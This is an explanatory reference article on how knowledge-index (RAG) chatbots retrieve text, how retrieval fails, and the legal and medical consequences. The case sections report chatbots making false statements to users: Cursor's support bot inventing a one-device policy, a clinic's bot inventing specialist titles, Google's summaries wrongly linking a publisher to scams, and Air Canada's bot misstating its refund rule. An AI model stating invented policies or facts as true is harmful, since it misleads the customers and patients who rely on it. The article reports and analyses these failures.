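# Chatbots that answer from a knowledge index in customer service and medicine: retrieval errors, indexing strategies and test results

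## How a chatbot answers from a knowledge index

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a method for building chatbots that look up text before they answer. A large language model, the program that writes a chatbot's replies, learns from a very large body of text and can answer many questions from that training alone. In a RAG system, a search program first finds relevant text in a collection chosen by the chatbot's owner, and the language model then uses that text to write its answer. Companies use RAG in customer service, and health services use it to keep answers consistent with medical guidance.

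The knowledge base is the collection of documents the chatbot searches, such as help pages, policy documents and clinical guidelines. The knowledge index is the searchable form of that collection. A passage, which engineers usually call a chunk, is a piece of a document that the index stores and returns as one unit.

The term "retrieval-augmented generation" and the basic design come from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Lewis, Perez and colleagues connected a language model to an index of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words each, and trained the search and text-generation parts together. Chatbot builders now mostly skip this joint training and paste the retrieved passages into the input of an already trained model.

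Much of the appeal of a knowledge index is that it keeps facts outside the model. A model's training data stops at some date and doesn't include material such as an airline's internal refund rules. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) recommends retrieval where facts change quickly, where readers need citations they can check, and where answers must stick to an official source. The index can also be updated without retraining the model. Lewis and colleagues tested this by asking their system who held 82 political offices that had changed hands between a 2016 and a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 index. When asked about 2018 with the 2016 index, it was right 4% of the time.

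### One question and five passages

Suppose an airline's help centre consists of five short passages.

1. Bereavement fares: Passengers travelling because of a death in the family can ask for a reduced fare, on form BR-7, before the trip. The airline does not reduce the fare of a completed trip.
2. Refunds: The holder of a refundable ticket can claim a full refund until departure.
3. Cancelled flights: If the airline cancels a flight, customers can choose a refund or a new booking.
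4. Baggage: Each passenger can check one bag of up to 23 kg.
5. Pets: Cats and small dogs can travel in the cabin for a fee.

A customer writes: "My grandmother died and I flew home for the funeral. Can I get a refund on my ticket?" Passage 1 holds the answer, and the answer is no. (Air Canada's chatbot once got a question much like this one wrong, and the airline had to pay.)

Before a customer asks anything, software splits the help pages into passages. Van Duijn and colleagues suggest passages of 300 to 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), with neighbours overlapping by 10 to 15% so that text near a cut keeps some of its context. A cut between the two sentences of passage 1 would separate the offer of a reduced fare from the rule that limits it, and a search might then return only the offer.

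Next, the software files each passage under keys that a search can use to find it. The usual keys are the passage's words and a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Some designs add others, such as a summary or the questions the passage answers.

The system first turns the customer's question into a query. The simplest query is the customer's own sentence. Many systems have a language model rewrite it first, for instance into a made-up answer, which tends to look more like the stored passages than a question does. Rewriting can improve or worsen retrieval. Ferrazzi, Cvjeticanin and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic RAG worth it?*, tested this kind of rewriting on four datasets. On a 100-point measure of ranking quality, it raised the score from 66 to 81 on fact-checking claims, made almost no difference on general questions, and lowered it by two or three points on finance questions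 and on a grammar forum.

The search program compares the query with the keys, ranks the passages and keeps the top few, in this example two. The system then assembles a prompt, the text that the language model receives, from instructions, the two passages and the customer's question. The instructions are typically to answer only from the passages, cite them, and say so when the passages are not enough. If passage 1 is in the prompt, a competent model will explain that the customer had to request the reduced fare before travelling, and will link to the policy.

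If the prompt holds passages 2 and 3 instead, the model will probably write an accurate answer about refundable tickets that never mentions bereavement. This is a retrieval error, which means that the passages given to the model lack what the question needs or include ones that are wrong for it. With five passages, the airline could avoid the problem by putting all of them in the prompt. A large help centre may have thousands, so its chatbot's answers depend heavily on how the passages are ranked.

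### Keyword search

The standard form of keyword search, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the question. Rare words count for more. The weight of a word is the logarithm of the total number of passages divided by the number that contain it, written IDF (inverse document frequency). In the help centre "can" occurs in all five passages, so its weight is log(5/5) = 0. "Refund" occurs in two and weighs log(5/2) = 0.92, and "ticket" occurs in one and weighs log(5/1) = 1.61. The full score, as van Duijn and colleagues give it, adds up over the words t of the question:

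BM25 = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg))

f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L_avg is the average passage length. The constant k₁ makes each repeat of a word add less to the score than the one before, and b keeps long passages from scoring higher merely because they contain more words.

Keyword search works badly for the grieving customer's question. Search engines commonly ignore small words such as "the" and "for", and without them passage 1 shares no words with the question. It refers to a death, a fare and a trip, while the customer wrote "died", "ticket" and "flew". Passage 2 ranks first, passage 3 ranks second, and passage 1 scores zero. Keyword search would work well for a customer who asked where to send form BR-7, because that code occurs in only one passage.

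### Embedding search

Embedding search (also called dense retrieval) is meant to bridge the gap between "died" and "death". A neural network converts each passage into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more, trained so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The system computes the passage vectors in advance. When a question arrives it computes one more vector and looks for the closest ones, usually by cosine similarity:

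cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ × ‖p‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths means that only direction counts. In a simplified example with two-number vectors, the first number stands loosely for "death in the family" and the second for "money back". (The numbers in real vectors have no such readable labels.) If the question is (4, 3) and passage 1 is (12, 5), their similarity is (48 + 15) / (5 × 13) = 0.97. If passage 2 is (5, 12), its similarity to the question is (20 + 36) / (5 × 13) = 0.86, so passage 1 is the closer match.

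*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes the search component that the first RAG system used. In the paper's example, embedding search can match a question about the "bad guy" in The Lord of the Rings to a passage about the "villain" Sauron. On real Google queries, the method put a passage with the answer among the first 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. BM25 did better on one of the five datasets, SQuAD, where people wrote questions with the passage in front of them and reused its words, which customers rarely do.

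Embedding search tends to miss exact strings. *Cognis* (2026), a paper on memory for chatbots, reports that it often misses names, dates and technical terms because the network gives similar-looking items nearly the same vector. For example, the codes BR-7 and BR-9 may have nearly the same vector even though they refer to entirely different forms.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* that vectors of a given length can produce only a limited number of different sets of top results, whatever the question. They then wrote 50,000 short descriptions of people's likes and asked questions such as who likes apples, each with two correct documents. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct documents in their first 100 results, while BM25 was close to perfect. When the researchers swapped in synonyms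 on a small version of the test, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below those of most of the embedding models. The test shows that the two methods fail in different situations, but it is probably a poor guide to how often a customer-service search fails, because it deliberately pairs documents in every possible combination, which help-centre questions don't.

### Recall at k and mean reciprocal rank

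To compare search methods, test designers write a set of questions and mark the passage that contains the answer to each one, called the gold passage. Two measures are very common in these tests.

Recall at k is the share of questions for which a gold passage is among the first k results. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average score across questions, where each question scores 1 divided by the rank of its first gold passage, or 0 if the search finds none. Suppose a test has three questions, and the search ranks the gold passage first for one question and third for another, and misses it for the last. Recall at 5 is 2/3, since two of the three questions have their passage in the first five results. MRR is (1 + 1/3 + 0) / 3 = 0.44.

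For a chatbot that passes five passages to its model, recall at 5 is the share of questions for which the model receives the marked evidence. MRR matters more when only one or two passages fit in the prompt. Van Duijn and colleagues, among others, define recall at k as the share of all relevant documents found, which gives the same result when each question has one marked passage. Recall and MRR both depend on how completely the passages are marked, because neither gives credit for finding an unmarked passage that also answers the question.

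### Hybrid search and reranking

Keyword and embedding search fail on different questions, so hybrid search runs both. A common way to merge the two result lists is reciprocal rank fusion, which scores each passage by adding up 1 / (60 + rank) for every list in which it appears. *SciClaimSeekers at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) takes the constant 60 from earlier research.

Fusion works well on the BR-7 question. Even if embedding search puts passage 1 last, it ranks first overall because it is first in the keyword list. On the bereavement question, fusion makes the result worse. Suppose embedding search ranks passages 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Passage 1 is absent from the keyword list, so it gets only 1/61 = 0.016. Passage 2 is first in that list and gets 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.033, while passage 3 is second and gets 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.032. Passage 1, the right one, drops to third and is left out if the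 prompt has room for only two passages.

Tests on real data give similarly mixed results. When Karpukhin and colleagues combined the two methods (by adding scores, not ranks), the combination beat both on SQuAD but fell slightly short of embedding search alone on the Google queries. In *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism*, Wang, Shaulsky and colleagues (2026) matched 1,656 statements about the genes of a social amoeba to the articles that support them. BM25 alone reached an MRR of 0.593, counting only the first ten results, and fusion with embedding search lowered it to 0.568. Hybrid search helps protect against the failure of either method, but it can do slightly worse on questions that one method already handled well.

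A reranker, a second model that reads the question together with each retrieved passage and reorders the list, can repair much of this. Because it reads the two together, it can connect the funeral with the death in the family and the flight home with the completed trip, and move passage 1 back to the top. Reranking slows the chatbot down because the model can't process the passages until it has the question, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends reranking only about 20 to 100 candidates. A reranker also can't restore a passage that the first search missed, so it helps to fetch more passages than the prompt will hold.

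The choice of reranker strongly affects retrieval. In the amoeba test, the strongest one raised MRR to 0.707, while a small general-purpose one lowered it to 0.541, below plain BM25. For one statement about a protein called DymA, BM25 ranked the right article second, and the small reranker moved it to 60th, below articles that matched the general topic but didn't mention the protein. The same error could happen with an airline's fare code. Van Duijn and colleagues still advise new builders to start with hybrid search plus a reranker, which seems a sensible default as long as they test it on their own questions.

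### Searching more than once

The methods described so far search the index a single time, which works only if the customer's question, as asked or after one rewrite, is enough to find the answer. An agent is a language model that controls the search, so it can inspect the results, change the query and try again. An agent that received passages 2 and 3 could search for "death in the family" and find passage 1.

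This works very well on hard research questions. In *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026), GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of 830 questions correctly using only a well-tuned BM25 search and tools for browsing and reading the results. However, those questions need evidence from about six documents on average, while many help-centre questions need one. In Ferrazzi and colleagues' simpler tests, agents searched again in only 10% of cases, and 53% of the documents they got back were the same as before. On average, the agents were better at rewriting questions, while a fixed pipeline with a reranker ranked the right documents higher.

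### Grounding and truth

A chatbot's owner usually wants its answers to be grounded. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) defines an answer as grounded if every claim in it can be attributed to a document in the knowledge base. Factuality is a separate property, which means agreement with what is generally known about the world.

A chatbot can retrieve the right passage and still answer wrongly, or answer correctly without it. Lewis and colleagues found that when no retrieved passage contained the answer, their system still answered 11.8% of questions correctly, because the model had learned the fact in training. This is useful in a quiz, but when a customer asks about an airline's refund rules, such an answer is effectively a guess, and the customer can't tell it from a quotation of the policy.

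A grounded answer can also be false. If the airline changed its bereavement rules last month and nobody replaced passage 1, the chatbot will retrieve the right passage, report it faithfully and cite it, but still misinform the customer. The citation lets the customer check that the answer matches the page, but not that the page is correct.

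## How a wrong answer becomes a financial loss or harmful advice

A wrong answer does damage only when someone acts on it. Customers have good reason to act on what a support chatbot tells them, because it appears on the company's site and under the company's name, and its answers read like policy. The legal essay *The Bot Gave Away the Store* connects this to apparent authority, a rule of US law that can bind a company to its agent's words when the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to rely on them. On this argument, customers have no reason to check what a branded chatbot in an official customer-service role tells them.

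Wrong answers are also hard to catch, because people mostly ask a chatbot about rules they don't know. Links help only those who open them, and according to an article on the BMJ's blog site, visits to websites fall by 40 to 60% when search engines show AI summaries. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, describes an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. One in nine claims had no support in the sources cited for it. Some of those claims may be true, so this isn't an error rate, but a reader who takes a link as proof will sometimes be mistaken.

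The same error can also repeat. A human agent who misremembers a refund rule misleads the callers of a few shifts, while a chatbot with a wrong passage in its index can mislead everyone who asks until somebody fixes it. A rough estimate of the yearly loss is:

loss = questions × share answered wrongly × share of misled customers who act on the answer × loss per customer

Suppose 1,000 people a year ask an airline's chatbot about bereavement fares, 40% of those who get a wrong answer act on it, and each of them loses C$650. If the passage the chatbot retrieves is correct but the chatbot misstates it 2% of the time, 20 people get a wrong answer, and the 8 who act on it lose C$5,200 in total. If the passage itself is out of date, all 1,000 get a wrong answer, and the 400 who act on it lose C$260,000. These figures are invented, except that C$650 is close to what one real customer lost.

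### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had to travel immediately, or who "have already travelled", could get the reduced fare by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip.

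Moffatt bought a ticket for C$794.98 and, five days later, a return ticket for C$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said by phone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there is no evidence that the two of them discussed claiming it afterwards. Moffatt applied on 17 November, well within the 90 days, and later sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. In February 2023 a representative conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The representative said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still didn't get the refund.

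The dispute went to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a case of negligent misrepresentation. To win such a case, a customer must prove that:

- the company owed the customer a duty of care;
- what it told the customer was untrue, inaccurate or misleading;
- it was negligent in saying so;
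- the customer reasonably relied on it;
- the customer suffered a loss as a result.

The tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because Moffatt was its customer. The chatbot's answer contradicted the airline's web page, and the tribunal concluded that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at short notice for the full fare. It also found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, since a customer has no way of knowing that one part of a website is right and another wrong.

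Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers replied that it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one against the other. Air Canada also relied on terms in its tariff, but never put them in evidence.

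The tribunal worked out that with the bereavement fare, plus taxes and charges, the two flights would have cost C$979.48. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees, C$812.02 in all. (It put the price Moffatt had paid at C$1,630.36, but the two tickets add up to C$1,640.36, so the award seems to be C$10 too low.)

The finding of negligence is the weakest part of the decision. Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the tribunal explained it so little. He notes that Air Canada could have described how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not careless. The airline also doesn't appear to have relied on any disclaimer in its website terms. A company with good test records and a clear warning might do better before the same tribunal.

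The case also probably did not involve generative AI. National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* quotes an Air Canada spokesperson as saying that the airline developed the chatbot before generative AI became available. The dates support the airline, because Moffatt's conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The tribunal heard no evidence about how the chatbot worked. News coverage has often ignored this uncertainty. In July 2026, PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* still presented the case under a heading about AI hallucinations. If the airline is right, the fault probably lay in the source text, because someone wrote a reply that contradicted the policy or left an old reply in place. Sookman concludes that the decision would then merely confirm the long-standing rule that companies are responsible for their programmed computers.

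A RAG chatbot could still make the same mistake, by answering from an outdated refund rule while linking to the current one.

### An invented login rule at Cursor

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, were logged out when they switched between devices. One of them wrote to customer support and soon got an email from "Sam", a bot. The email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to CCStartup's *Company apologizes after AI support agent invents policy that causes user uproar* (2025), but no such policy existed. The user didn't know that Sam was a bot and posted about the reply on Reddit. Other programmers took it as confirmation of a new policy, and some announced that they had cancelled their subscriptions. Fortune reported a wave of cancellations.

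The error came from the model's writing, since there was no such policy to retrieve. It is unclear whether the bot searched a knowledge base and, if it did, whether anything there explained the logouts. A missing passage may well have contributed, because a help centre often can't yet answer a question about a new software fault. PYMNTS describes this type of error as a system filling a gap in its knowledge with something that sounds plausible.

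Cursor lost paying customers without any court order, which may have cost it far more than C$812. Those customers gave up a tool because of a rule that didn't exist. A single email from the bot misled many people after its recipient posted about it.

### A clinic's chatbot invents medical titles

A German case from 2026 is closer to the systems this reference covers, because the chatbot apparently used a knowledge index. Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company, is run by two doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, neither of whom has specialist training in plastic surgery. In April 2025 someone asked the chatbot on the company's website whether they were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it answered yes. Asked for their exact title, it called them specialists in "aesthetic medicine", and in a third reply specialists in "aesthetic treatments". Neither of the last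 two titles exists in Germany. All three replies ended with an offer to book an appointment.

A consumer association sued, and on 12 May 2026 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm ruled against the company. According to the judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW has put online, the company said that a contractor built the chatbot using only the company's web pages and FAQs, stored in a vector database. Both sides agreed that these texts contained no false statement about the two doctors' qualifications.

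The source was therefore not at fault. The model must have invented at least the two titles that don't exist. Retrieval may have contributed to the first answer, because the website had at some point advertised other doctors at the company, some of them former employees, as specialists in plastic surgery. A search for "specialist" and "plastic surgery" could easily return a passage about one of them, and the model could then give the title to the wrong people. The judgment doesn't settle whether this happened.

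The company argued that it did not control individual answers and could not have foreseen these. The court replied that patients considering cosmetic procedures obviously want to know whether the doctor is a specialist. It also pointed to how easily the company had fixed the problem. After the association's warning letter, the company switched the chatbot off, added an instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist", and installed a filter that blocked the word in replies. The court saw no reason why the company couldn't have added both safeguards before launch.

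The two sides also disagreed about how far people trust chatbots. The company said that the public knows AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles, which were correct. The court found no basis for this and thought that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers distrusted them. This is a persuasive reply to a company that promotes its own chatbot, but the court cited no measurements of consumers' trust.

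The company had to pay €260 for the warning letter, with interest, and the costs of the case. It faces fines of up to €250,000 if it repeats the claims. The court permitted an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) groups the ruling with Moffatt as an early sign that judges will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. Moffatt had to prove reliance and a loss, but the association only had to show that the answers were misleading and could influence a consumer's decision, without any patient coming forward.

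### Google's AI Overviews and the Munich ruling

In January 2026 someone searched Google for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI Overview began with "yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices. It mentioned subscription traps and changing company names, and advised readers to be extremely careful. A second search six days later produced a similar answer, which stated that Verlagshaus24 was "also known as" Medienverlag24, a different company.

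None of it was true of the publisher, as far as the evidence showed. On 28 May 2026 the regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages connected the publisher with the other companies. The first source Google listed was a law firm's warning about a different company. The warning may have been accurate, but it didn't mention the publisher. The search apparently made the first error by returning that page, probably because the names were similar, and the model made the second by writing that the two companies belonged together.

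German courts had previously held search engines liable for other people's content only after someone notified them of an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It reasoned that Google's summary presented the results in its own words and structure and, above all, contained claims found in none of them. The publisher could not sue the linked pages' authors over claims they had never made, so protecting Google would have left the publisher without a remedy. The court also said that Google was able to compare the summary with its sources but had not done so even after the publisher complained.

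That complaint shows how slowly a company may correct a repeating error. The publisher's lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process the email and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still returned much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Later summaries warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company.

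Google argued that readers know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court responded by citing a principle from German press law that a newspaper is liable for a false headline even if the article corrects it, because many people read only the front page. It added that a summary would be much less useful if readers had to check every link.

The publisher won an injunction (an order to stop) but no damages. Google faces fines of up to €250,000 for each violation and must pay 80% of the court fees. *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (PPC Land) explains that two smaller claims failed, one because the disputed sentence appeared in neither summary. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal.

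Four days after the Munich ruling, a court in Berlin decided a case about AI Overviews in Google's favour. A perfume maker had objected to summaries that named its brands while pointing readers to cheaper imitations. The court found that users see such text as a summary of other websites, and that Google was not using the brands in its own advertising. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), thinks the two courts disagree about whose statements these summaries are. Another firm, SKW Schwarz, in *KI Flash* (2026), considers the rulings compatible, since the Berlin summaries largely matched the search results and linked to a source for each statement. The second reading is more convincing, because the Berlin case was about trademarks and its summaries were not false in the way the Munich ones were.

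Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that the Munich principle applies to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. Appeals are likely, so it is too early to be sure. But a company with its own support chatbot would find it harder than Google to claim that it only passes on other people's content, because it chose the documents in the knowledge base and probably wrote most of them.

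### How wrong medical answers harm people

A wrong medical answer can harm patients who act on it, for example by leading them to delay care. Suppose someone's face droops and one arm goes weak for ten minutes, and then both recover. This may be a mini-stroke, which needs urgent assessment because a full stroke can follow within days. A chatbot that retrieves a passage about Bell's palsy, a usually temporary weakness of the face, might suggest a routine appointment the following week.

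A chatbot can give a wrong dose if software splits a leaflet in the wrong place before indexing it. Methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis is taken once a week, and patients have died after taking it every day by mistake. If the split separates the number of tablets from the words "once a week", the chatbot may retrieve the amount without the interval.

Patients may also stop a treatment they need. Taking steroid tablets long-term reduces the body's own production of cortisol, so someone who stops suddenly can become dangerously ill. A question about side effects will probably retrieve a list of them, which gives the patient reasons to stop. The warning to reduce the dose gradually may be in another passage that the search ranked lower.

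False reassurance is the hardest of these harms to notice, because a patient who believes all is well doesn't ask again. In January 2026 the Guardian reported that a Google AI Overview listed normal ranges for liver blood tests without allowing for differences such as age and sex. Specialists warned that people with serious liver disease could conclude they were healthy and skip a follow-up appointment. Google later removed the summaries for some of these searches. Another AI Overview advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Specialists said this was the opposite of the right advice, because these patients need enough calories to get through treatment.

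These were warnings about possible harm, not reports of injured patients. It is also unknown which part of the system failed. For the pancreatic cancer advice, the search may have returned text about pancreatitis, an inflammation of the pancreas for which doctors often recommend eating less fat. That would be the same type of retrieval error as in Munich, with two diseases confused instead of two companies. In the liver example, the sources may have lacked the context, or the model may have dropped it while summarizing.

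Google's AI Overviews don't show a disclaimer when users first see medical advice, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*. When the disclaimer does appear, it is below the summary in smaller, lighter type. Google did not deny this, but it says that AI Overviews tell people when it is important to seek expert advice. A disclaimer below the summary will probably do little for people who read the first lines and act on them.

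Nobody knows how often such answers injure people. Menczer (2026) points out in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI guidance causes harm, no record exists outside the platform, users have no channel for reporting it, and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. The shortage of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare, and much of what researchers know comes from controlled studies of misleading medical answers. Menczer also acknowledges benefits, such as plain-language explanations at any hour and better access for people who face language barriers, which are equally hard to measure from outside.

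### Who bears the loss

In customer service, the customer usually loses the money first and has to work to get it back. It took Moffatt 15 months of forms, emails and legal proceedings to recover C$812. Most people would probably give up over a sum that small, so companies likely pay for only a small part of what their chatbots' errors cost customers. They pay more when customers leave, as at Cursor, or when a court threatens a large fine for the next violation.

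A company that has to pay may try to recover the money from the chatbot's developer. In the Hamm case, the clinic had to answer for its contractor's work as well as its own. Lawyers interviewed by National Magazine say it is unsettled in Canada whether a developer owes any duty of care to a customer it has no contract with. They expect a developer to blame the company for training the chatbot badly, and the company to blame the product.

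When a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, the patient bears the injury, and money can only partly compensate for it. The claim is also harder to prove. Moffatt had a screenshot and two ticket prices, so the tribunal could calculate the loss by subtracting one price from the other. A patient who went to hospital too late has to show what the chatbot said, that they relied on it, and that earlier treatment would have changed the outcome of an illness they already had.

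The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive will make some of these claims easier. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume either the defect or the causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so a European customer in Moffatt's position could not claim under it.

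Even an injured patient could have trouble claiming compensation under EU product liability law. An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong health advice does not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The preamble of the EU's revised Product Liability Directive likewise states that information is not a product.

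A chatbot's manufacturer could argue that a wrong dose is just information, like the horseradish tip. The patient could answer that the leaflet was correct and the software malfunctioned by retrieving only half of it. The patient seems to have the better argument if a company sells the software specifically to give medical guidance and the error came from retrieval or from the model's writing. The manufacturer has a stronger case if the chatbot accurately repeated a mistake in a hospital's own document. The patient would then probably have to sue the hospital under national law, which in many countries means proving negligence.

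## Kinds of retrieval error and what the model does with them

To fix a wrong answer, a company has to find out which part of the system produced it. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024) made an early list of the ways these systems fail in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*. They had built three systems: a tool for PhD students reading research papers, a tutor for a university course with 200 students, and a test system that answered 1,000 biomedical questions from 4,017 scientific articles. Three of the seven failure points arise before the model writes anything. The answer may not be in the documents, the right passage may rank too low, or a later step that trims the results may drop it. In the other four, the model has the passage but overlooks the answer in it, ignores the requested format, answers at the wrong level of detail, or leaves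 something out.

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) extends the list to 16 types and, more usefully, counts the errors of each type. It leaves out faults in the documents themselves, which is a serious gap for a company whose policies change, so outdated passages need to be added to the list.

### Six retrieval errors

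Sometimes the knowledge base doesn't contain the answer. A passenger might ask whether she can check a surfboard when the airline's help centre has only the rule about one bag of up to 23 kg. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, point out that embedding search always returns its closest passages, even when the index doesn't hold the answer. The model may then reply that a surfboard under 23 kg is fine. It may also take missing information to mean that the answer is no. Leung and colleagues asked their system how much a company had raised in December 2018, which the documents didn't cover, and it answered that the company had raised nothing. This kind of error could harm a patient who asks whether she can take St John's wort with the contraceptive pill. If the clinic's leaflet lists only prescription drugs that interact with the pill, a chatbot may conclude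 that the herb is safe, although it can make the pill less effective. Better search won't help in these cases, so somebody has to add the missing information or the chatbot has to decline to answer.

In other cases the answer is in the index but ranks too low, as the bereavement passage did when the prompt had room for only two. Two-part questions are prone to this. When Leung and colleagues asked about the financing of two companies, the top-ranked passages were all about one of them. In medicine, a parent might write that a feverish child has "spots that stay when I press them". The passage with the urgent advice may use the doctors' term, "non-blanching rash", so general advice about fevers could rank above it. The usual remedies are to rewrite the question, use hybrid search, or give the model more passages.

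An outdated passage is harder to catch, because the search works as intended. If the airline lowers its baggage limit to 20 kg and publishes a new page without deleting the old one, the two pages will have nearly the same words and vectors, so either could rank first. Doctors used to recommend daily aspirin to many healthy older people to prevent a first heart attack. US guidelines now advise people aged 60 and over against starting it for that purpose, because of the risk of bleeding. The model's training data contains the old advice too, so its memory is an unreliable safeguard. *LayerRAG-Bench* (2026), a test built from current and superseded versions of 80 company policies, does not give an answer credit merely because a stale document supports it. A chatbot's owner can delete old pages, or store dates with the passages so that the search can filter by them.

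Chatbots also make mistakes when they retrieve passages about a similar product, drug or patient group. A customer with a WM-200 washing machine may get the warranty terms for the WM-200S. People confuse hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, with hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure, and a search program that tolerates misspellings might too. A passage can also cover the right drug but the wrong patient group. Ibuprofen is a routine painkiller for most adults, but doctors advise against it in late pregnancy. Filtering by product, drug or patient group helps when the question includes that information. But many customers don't know their model number, and a pregnant patient may not think to mention the pregnancy, so the chatbot sometimes has to ask.

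Splitting a document can also separate a passage from its exception or condition, as with the bereavement fare and the weekly methotrexate dose. It can also make a passage harder for the search to find. In one of Leung and colleagues' examples, the passage explaining why the Philippines gets so many typhoons referred to it only as "the country", so the search ranked the passage too low to be useful. They recommend splitting at paragraphs and headings.

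Finally, two passages can conflict. A shop's returns page may allow 30 days while its Christmas notice allows 60. A national guideline and a hospital's own protocol may recommend different antibiotics for the same infection because resistance varies by location. Both can be correct in their own setting, so the chatbot should work out which one applies or report the disagreement. In *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a test of 13 models on business tasks, the best model recognized factual conflicts in only 44.3% of cases.

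### How often each step fails

Leung and colleagues built a typical system with fixed-length passages, embedding search, a reranker and a language model. They asked it 3,108 English questions about finance, law and medicine. An automatic grader marked 832 answers (27%) as wrong. The researchers checked 406 of these by hand, confirmed that 377 were wrong, and assigned each confirmed error to the earliest step that had failed.

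| Step | Wrong answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents into passages | 77 | 20% |
| Search | 161 | 43% |
| Reranking | 46 | 12% |
| Writing the answer | 93 | 25% |

So about three quarters of the errors began before the model started writing its answer. This figure is inflated by the rule of attributing each error to the earliest step that failed, because it doesn't count the model's failure to notice a poor passage and abstain. The researchers built software to sort all 832 errors, and it attributed 33% of them to the writing step, more than the human labels did. The software agreed with the human labels on the step in only 58% of cases, so the human counts are more reliable.

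The software also sorted errors by type. Pure invention was fairly rare, at 34 of the 832, compared with 178 for misreading the passages.

The researchers then split the documents between sentences instead of at fixed lengths, retrieved more passages, and gave more of them to the model. With these changes, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534. Errors from a lost connection between passages dropped from 207 to 78, and missed passages from 229 to 122. Invented answers rose from 34 to 53, perhaps because some questions that had failed at an earlier step now reached the model. On a second dataset, where people had prepared self-contained paragraphs in advance, the software found no splitting errors.

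### What the model does without the right passage

A model can answer from memory when the retrieved passages don't contain enough information. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that leading 2024 models still gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time in such cases. Some of these were lucky guesses, since a guess at a yes/no question is right half the time. Guesses will probably be right less often when customers ask a support chatbot about a company's internal rules.

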